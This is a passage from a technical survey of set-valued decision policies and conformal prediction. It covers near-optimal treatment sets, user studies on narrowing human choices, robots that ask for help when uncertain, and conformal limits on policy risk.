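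Off-policy evaluation can estimate the average return of a specified way of picking treatments if the records contain enough similar decisions and all the information that affected both treatment and survival. If doctors withheld a treatment for a reason missing from the records, such as how a patient looked at the bedside, it can't show that the sets would save lives. A clinical trial would provide much stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these methods and say they mainly aimed to find reasonable alternatives rather than the best treatment for sepsis.

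### Sets from competing outcomes

All of these sets depend on a single reward, but patients may care about several outcomes. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) considers a depression drug that can also cause fatigue. Combining symptoms and physical functioning into one score would require fixing their relative weights, and patients may disagree about those weights.

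Clinicians using their method specify only how large a difference in each outcome would matter by itself. The method recommends a single treatment if that treatment is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it recommends both. In the table, higher scores are better and a difference of 5 points matters on either scale.

| Treatment A's effect on symptoms, compared with B | A's effect on physical functioning, compared with B | Recommended set |
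|---|---|---|
| 8 points better | 2 points worse | A |
| 8 points better | 7 points worse | A and B |
| 2 points better | 1 point worse | A and B |

The choice matters a great deal in the second row, where it depends on the patient's preferences, but hardly matters in the third. A system that shows only the set hides this difference, so it should also show the predicted outcomes.

Laber and colleagues compared their sets with fixed exchange rates between the two outcomes, in simulations where patients had different preferences. When the outcomes often conflicted, a slightly wrong exchange rate could do almost as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the set. Choosing the better treatment in the set 75% of the time did fairly well throughout. When most patients had one clearly best treatment, even always choosing the worst treatment in the set did better than choosing correctly from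 all treatments 75% of the time. The 75% figure is an assumption, and the simulations can't show whether real clinicians would achieve it.

With two rounds of treatment, the best first treatment may depend on what the doctor chooses later. Laber and colleagues' method looks at later rules that always pick from the second-round sets, and keeps each first treatment that it would recommend under at least one of them. To make the calculation manageable, it considers only rules that compare a weighted sum of the patient's data with a threshold. Milani Fard and Pineau's worst-case condition is much stricter, because it must hold whatever the doctor chooses later. Laber and colleagues' method preserves more choice, but gives no comparable protection against bad later choices.

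### Whether people choose well from the sets

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their sets in an online game. Players had ten clicks to move between Wikipedia pages and tried to reach as many pages containing a target word as they could. Some players saw words highlighted by a set-valued policy with ε = 0.1. The computer played by choosing randomly among the words its single best action recommended. The table gives the average number of pages with the target word.

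| Target word | Computer | People alone | People with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

People with hints did better than people alone on the first three words, with p-values between 0.012 and 0.049. For "animal", where the computer was much worse than people, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The study suggests that people can combine their own knowledge with a reasonably good model. But no group saw only the words from the single best action, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from offering a set.

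Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, ran a much larger study, in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a firefighting game. At each step, the player put out the fire on one tile while it spread at random to others. A trained network estimated the value of each choice, and players had to choose from a set based on these estimates. With the best set size, their average reward was about 30% higher than that of people who could choose any burning tile. It was also 2.3% higher than the network's own, although the network did much better than people alone.

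The gain over the network is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but small. The researchers tried many set sizes and reported the gain for the best one, which may exaggerate the benefit. Still, the result supports narrowing people's options instead of replacing people or leaving them unaided. The researchers also developed an algorithm that finds a good set size by trying several, discarding ranges that do badly and searching the remaining ones more closely.

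These sets don't guarantee a limit on how much someone could lose by choosing the worst action offered. The method rescales the estimated values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then includes actions that score close to 1. With a margin of 0.1, it could exclude an action whose estimated value is only 0.002 below the best if all the actions have similar values. If the worst action were 100 below the best, it could include one that is 10 below. Straitouri and colleagues optimised the average reward and acknowledge that dangerous tasks would need further safeguards. Neither of these user studies involved doctors making treatment decisions.

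### Similar estimates can all be wrong

A near-optimal set shows which actions have similar estimated values, but not whether those estimates are correct. If the value network is overconfident in unfamiliar states, its errors will carry through the worst-case calculation into the sets.

The size of a near-optimal set doesn't indicate how certain the estimates are. In the cup example, the estimated gap between the grips was 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and a 5% margin includes both grips. If the robot collected enough data to confirm that gap, the margin would still include both, because the rim would be only slightly worse. If the estimates were instead 1.00 for the handle and 0.90 for the rim, with the original amount of data, the set would contain only the handle, although the chance that the rim was better would be about 11%.

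The same problem affects the treatment sets. If 30% of the patients in a group reach remission, a 2% margin is 0.6 percentage points. With 100 patients on a treatment, the standard error of its remission rate would be about 4.6 points. To reduce the standard error of the difference between two treatments' remission rates to 0.3 points, a trial would need about 47,000 patients on each treatment.

Milani Fard and Pineau added random noise to the rewards and found that their sets changed moderately even when the noise was about as large as the rewards. That suggests some stability, but a stable set can still leave out the best action. They distinguish between offering several actions because their values are similar and offering them because the data can't identify the best one, and their algorithms address only the first case. They leave open how to find the smallest set that contains the best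 action with a chosen probability, which requires a statistical guarantee on coverage instead of a margin on value.

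## Action sets with a coverage guarantee

With conformal prediction, the developer chooses an error allowance α, such as 10%, and the method returns sets of actions that contain the right one in at least 90% of new situations, on average. The method needs a sample of situations labeled with the right action. This label is usually the action an expert took or the user intended, because nobody can directly observe which action has the highest expected return.

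### From calibration cases to a set of actions

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when an action looks wrong to the policy. A simple choice is 1 minus the action's probability.
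2. Calculate the score of the right action in each of the 99 cases, which must not come from the policy's training data.
3. Sort these scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n cases, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, keep every action whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the rank in step 3 is larger than n, every action stays in the set. Ruling out any action therefore requires at least nine cases with an allowance of 10%, and at least 99 with an allowance of 1%.

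The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The proof takes four steps:

1. Add the score of the right action in the new case to the 99 calibration scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
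2. The new score is therefore among the 90 smallest of the 100 with probability 90%.
3. When it is, it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, because removing a score from a list can't lower the value at rank 90.
4. The right action therefore passes the threshold with probability at least 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

The proof doesn't assume that the policy's probabilities are accurate. They can be badly miscalibrated and the sets will still have the promised coverage.

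### What overconfidence does to the sets

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions. It always gives its top action a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, and the top action is right in 80 of the 99 calibration cases. The right action then has a score of 0.02 in 80 cases and 0.99 in 19. The 90th smallest score is 0.99, so the set includes all three actions in every new situation. It always contains the right action but doesn't help to choose it.

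If the favourite had been right in 90 cases, the threshold would have been 0.02 and every set would have contained only the favourite. With 89 right, the threshold would again have been 0.99. A single case changes the sets from one action to three because the policy's scores take only two values.

Now suppose a second policy has the same favourites but is less certain in hard cases.

| Cases | Probabilities | How often each action is right |
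|---|---|---|
| 60 easy cases | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 60, 0, 0 |
| 39 hard cases | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 20, 15, 4 |

This policy's top-ranked action is also right in 80 cases, but the 90th smallest score is 0.60. The sets contain only that action in easy cases and two actions in hard ones, and they include the right action in 95 of the 99 cases. The agent could act alone about 61% of the time.

Temperature scaling wouldn't make the first policy's sets smaller. A temperature of 2.2 changes its probabilities to roughly 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, which match its success rate, but the threshold becomes 0.90 and every set still contains all three actions. To get smaller sets, the developer needs a score that distinguishes the cases in which the policy is likely to be wrong.

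### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal sets to decide when a robot should act and when it should ask a person. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's method, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score. The robot acts if the conformal set contains one option and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

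If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, the robot can choose wrongly only when the set leaves that option out, so the coverage guarantee also applies to choosing the right plan. The guarantee also has to hold for the one calibration set the developer collects. With 99 cases, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and lowered the allowed error rate, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would give at least the promised coverage.

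"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. The rule was tuned in simulation to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo. The target success rate was 75% for sorting toy food and 85% for tasks in an office kitchen.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Average set size | Steps with a request for help |
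|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

KnowNo chose the right plan as often as intended and asked for help less often than the simpler rule. But in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, because a robot with the right plan can still fail to carry it out. It also asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials.

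The experiments used Google's PaLM-2L. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, it tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. Plan success still reached 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. As in the example with three actions, a poor score preserved coverage but made the sets less useful.

### Covering every step of an episode

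The steps of an episode aren't exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore give each calibration episode a single score, based on the model's lowest probability for the right action at any step. They calculate one threshold from these scores and apply it at every step of a new episode. If the right action with the lowest probability passes the threshold, the right actions at all the other steps pass too. As long as the robot takes the right action each time, it stays in the kind of situation that the calibration episodes covered.

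Longer episodes need larger sets to keep the same guarantee for the whole episode. Suppose the right action has a probability above 0.3 at 98% of steps, independently across steps. It then stays above 0.3 throughout only 82% of ten-step episodes, so guaranteeing 90% coverage for the whole episode requires a cut-off below 0.3.

In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) show what can happen if a developer ignores this and treats every step as a separate case. They studied agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. With an allowance of 30%, two of the four policies produced sets containing only the most probable action. Those policies were right at most steps, so the 70th percentile of the scores was no higher than the score of the most probable action. With either policy, an agent that asks for help only when its set contains several actions would never have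 asked.

ENCP also uses the worst score in each episode, but first divides every score by 2 minus the policy's highest action probability. This makes the sets larger when the policy is less confident. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the agent keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.34 when the most likely action has a probability of 0.90. If the most likely action has a probability of only 0.40, the minimum drops to 0.04.

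When Feliren and colleagues divided similar episodes at random between calibration and testing, coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. It fell short of the target in buildings that weren't in the calibration episodes. According to the abstract, ENCP met every target in new buildings, but that result is for the average share of steps covered. By that measure, a ten-step route with one missed action is 90% covered, even though the missed action may send the agent the wrong way.

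A set can also guide a search without human help. In *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot looks for an object such as a chair in an unfamiliar apartment. GPT-5 Nano scores each possible move, and the robot takes the highest-scoring move it hasn't tried. If no move scores at least 0.06, the robot turns back and tries another branch. To set this cut-off, the researchers searched 500 simulated episodes for the route to the goal whose lowest-scoring move had the highest score.

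Calibration raised the success rate from 81% to 86% on one set of simulated buildings and from 68.5% to 77% on another, with 200 episodes each. In real apartments, the robot succeeded in 20 of 24 trials with calibration and 16 of 24 without it. None of these differences is conclusive by itself, but success was higher with calibration in all three comparisons. The formal guarantee adds less. It ensures that the robot keeps a route to the goal in 70% of simulated episodes and 55% of real ones, but the uncalibrated robot already succeeded more often than that in the real apartments and the first set of simulated buildings, and almost as often in the second. For the real apartments, the guarantee also holds only if the simulated ones were representative.

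### When none of the actions is good enough

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their system draws ten possible action sequences from a robot policy, predicts the result of each, and has a language model describe the results in words. A second model then judges which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal calibration, again with one score per episode, gives three possible responses:

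- if the set contains one action sequence, the robot carries it out;
- if it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant;
- if it contains only "none of the above", a person guides the robot, and the robot learns from the correction.

KnowNo's sets need to contain only one acceptable option, but Yuan and colleagues require theirs to contain every acceptable option. Otherwise the robot might guess what an ambiguous instruction meant without asking.

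They also found that the judging model was overconfident, which made the sets too large. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sequences put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to approve them without accounting for the chance that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had the model first list the possible meanings of the request, each with a probability, and then judge the options under each meaning. If it assigns a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" should receive about 10% of the probability.

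With this change, the sets generally reached their target coverage of 85% with fewer questions than the other scoring methods. The test had only 40 cases per task, so a measured coverage of 85% could mean a true coverage anywhere from 74% to 96%. In the cup-moving task, people controlled the robot for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene. This comparison counts each question as a single time step, which favours a system that asks questions.

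### When a set is the right thing to report

The same procedure can also produce sets of possible outcomes, such as diagnoses. Someone then has to choose one action without knowing which outcome is true. Whether the set is enough to make that choice depends on what the person wants.

Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, and a doctor can choose a targeted or a broad treatment. The table shows how much good each would do.

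| Condition | Probability | Targeted treatment | Broad treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 15% | 20 | 60 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 40 |

A doctor who wants the best average result should choose the targeted treatment, which has an expected value of 83, against 67 for the broad one. The broad treatment is the better choice if she wants the highest result she can guarantee with 90% probability, because the set {A, B} contains the true condition with probability 95%, and the worst result within that set is 60 for the broad treatment and 20 for the targeted one.

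Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a decision-maker of the second kind loses nothing by seeing only a well-chosen set of outcomes and taking the action whose worst case in that set is best. Simeone (2026) gives a short proof for a single situation in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If the set contains the true outcome, the result is at least as good as the action's worst case in the set, so 90% coverage guarantees that worst case with probability at least 90%. Conversely, suppose some action guarantees a level V with probability 90%. Then the set of all outcomes in which it achieves at least V has 90% coverage, and its worst case in that set is at least V. Kiyani and colleagues extend the result to guarantees that hold on average over situations, which conformal prediction provides.

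The set has to suit the decision. The set {A, B, C} also has enough coverage, but it guarantees only 40. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best set doesn't always consist of the most probable outcomes, because leaving out a harmful outcome can raise the guarantee more than leaving out a rarer one. A set designed for one doctor's priorities may therefore serve another poorly.

Someone who wants the best average result needs calibrated probabilities, not just a set. A doctor can't tell from {A, B} alone whether A has a probability of 80% or 20%, and her choice depends on it. If the probabilities are calibrated, choosing the action with the highest expected value according to the forecast does at least as well on average as any other rule based on the same forecast.

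### Guarantees for each action

A guarantee that holds on average across all patients can hide a dangerous action. Suppose a system recommends surgery for 10% of patients and a drug for the rest. If outcomes fall below the promised level for half of the surgical patients and 5.6% of those given the drug, the overall failure rate is still about 10%, as promised.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases that receive it. This is harder than calibrating separately for men and women, because a patient's group depends on the patient's set. Enlarging the set can change the recommended treatment, which moves the patient into another group and alters that group's coverage. Their method calibrates a threshold for every action and works for a limited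 list of actions. It can be too cautious, since it may recommend a safe default in borderline cases where a specialised treatment would have been better.

A treatment can also change the outcome itself, as well as the outcome's value. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore use a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. Even if each action's set has 90% coverage, coverage may be lower for the chosen action. Suppose treatment 1's set leaves out the bad outcome that would occur for one tenth of patients, and treatment 2's set does so for a different tenth. The omission makes the treatment look safer, so a rule based on the worst case will tend to choose it for those patients. Coverage for the chosen treatment could then be only 80%.

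Zheng and Jin prove that a decision-maker who wants a guaranteed level needs coverage only for the outcome of the action the sets lead them to choose. Their method calibrates for this coverage directly. They report that it kept its coverage and gave better results than existing methods in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment.

### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

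Conformal calibration can also limit a policy's action probabilities. A penalty for leaving a reference policy has a similar purpose, but the developer has to guess how large it should be. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead start from the risk the developer will accept, such as a 15% chance that an action breaks a constraint. They combine a safe policy π₀ with a new policy π₁ that promises higher reward:

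π_β(a) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a) and β · π₀(a)

A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one. Suppose the safe policy assigns three actions probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, while the new policy assigns them 10%, 10% and 80%. The third action breaks the constraint 30% of the time when it is taken, and the other two never do.

| β | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Chance of breaking the constraint |
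|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 24% |

A developer who knew these risks and would accept 15% could choose β = 2, but in practice the developer has only records from the safe policy. At β = 2, the third action is five times as likely as it was under the safe policy, so each record of it counts five times. The method also adds one imaginary violation with the largest possible weight, to allow for the unknown next case.

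Suppose ten of 100 records involve the third action, and three of those ten broke the constraint. The estimated risk at β = 2 is (3 × 5 + 5) / (100 + 5), or 19%, which is above the 15% limit. The largest β that meets the limit is about 1.28, which gives the third action a probability of 39%. The method finds this value by starting from the safe policy and raising β until the estimate would exceed the limit. Choosing instead the policy furthest from the safe one that still looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data had underestimated.

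The theorem limits the expected risk to the developer's chosen level plus a small term, which is larger if replacing one record could change β substantially. It assumes that the safe policy really is safe and that the situations stay the same. The exact weights take too much computation over many rounds, so the method approximates them in practice.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose which examples to label from three datasets, including one on the movements of a robot arm. The method kept violations at the chosen limit of 20% while prediction errors fell, in some cases to below their level without the limit. In the second task, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Moderate limits, which still allowed over 60% of proposals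 to be unusable, slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer trials.

The constraints in both tasks were artificial, and the main consequence of breaking them was wasted effort. The experiments are good evidence that the method can control a measurable violation rate, but they don't test it where a single violation would cause serious harm.

A third experiment used a related method to remove doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. The share of false claims among those left in the answers stayed at or below each chosen limit, and the method retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. The method adjusts a threshold for claims and leaves the policy unchanged.

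### Whether sets help people decide

Most of these guarantees assume that whoever receives a set chooses correctly from it. Ren and colleagues assumed that people always gave the right answer, and Feliren and colleagues used a simulated helper that knew the right answer. Suppose a robot's sets have 90% coverage, the robot asks for help 60% of the time, and people pick the right option 90% of the time when the set contains it. If coverage is the same whether or not the robot asks, its success rate is about 85% instead of 90%.

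Hullman and colleagues argue that the value of conformal sets to human decision-makers remains unclear. A set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, and there is no single correct way to choose from it. A doctor who sees "melanoma or psoriasis" might pick the likelier condition, test for the more dangerous one, or look for more evidence. Acting on the worst case is the best rule for someone who wants a guaranteed level of utility, but many doctors may not want that.

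People can also misread the guarantee. Hullman and colleagues cite medical studies that describe conformal sets as measures of uncertainty about an individual patient, although the 90% coverage is an average over patients. A doctor may also have information about the patient that the model lacks, and the guarantee doesn't show how to combine that information with the set.

The best direct evidence for narrowing people's choices is still the firefighting game, but its sets had no coverage guarantee. A study of conformal sets would need to compare them with calibrated probabilities and a single recommendation from the same model. It should also account for the fact that some mistakes are more harmful than others. For example, a doctor who tests for melanoma may be making a good decision even if psoriasis is more likely and turns out to be the diagnosis.

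### When the guarantee fails

Average coverage can hide poor coverage in the cases that matter most. Suppose 80% of a robot's tasks are easy and its sets have 98% coverage on them, but only 58% on the hard tasks. Average coverage is 90%, so the sets still meet a 90% guarantee. A developer who can identify the hard tasks in advance can calibrate them separately, though this requires enough cases of each kind. According to Hullman and colleagues, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual situation without assumptions about how the data arise.

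If hard tasks increase from 20% to 50% of the same robot's tasks, average coverage falls to 78%, even though the robot is no worse at either kind of task. Giving more weight to hard calibration cases can correct this if the developer knows how the mix has changed. Other methods raise the threshold after recent misses, but they work only if someone eventually reveals the right action.

A policy can also bias the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer keeps recalibrating on recent cases, which a helper labels by choosing an action from the set. Cases in which the set left out the right action are then not recorded, so every recorded score is below the old threshold. Taking the 90th percentile of these scores lowers the threshold, and coverage falls from 90% to about 81%. After another round it is about 73%, although the records show no misses. The developer can avoid this by having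 someone label a random sample of situations, including those in which the robot acted alone or the set left out the right action. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate whenever their robot has learned from new corrections.
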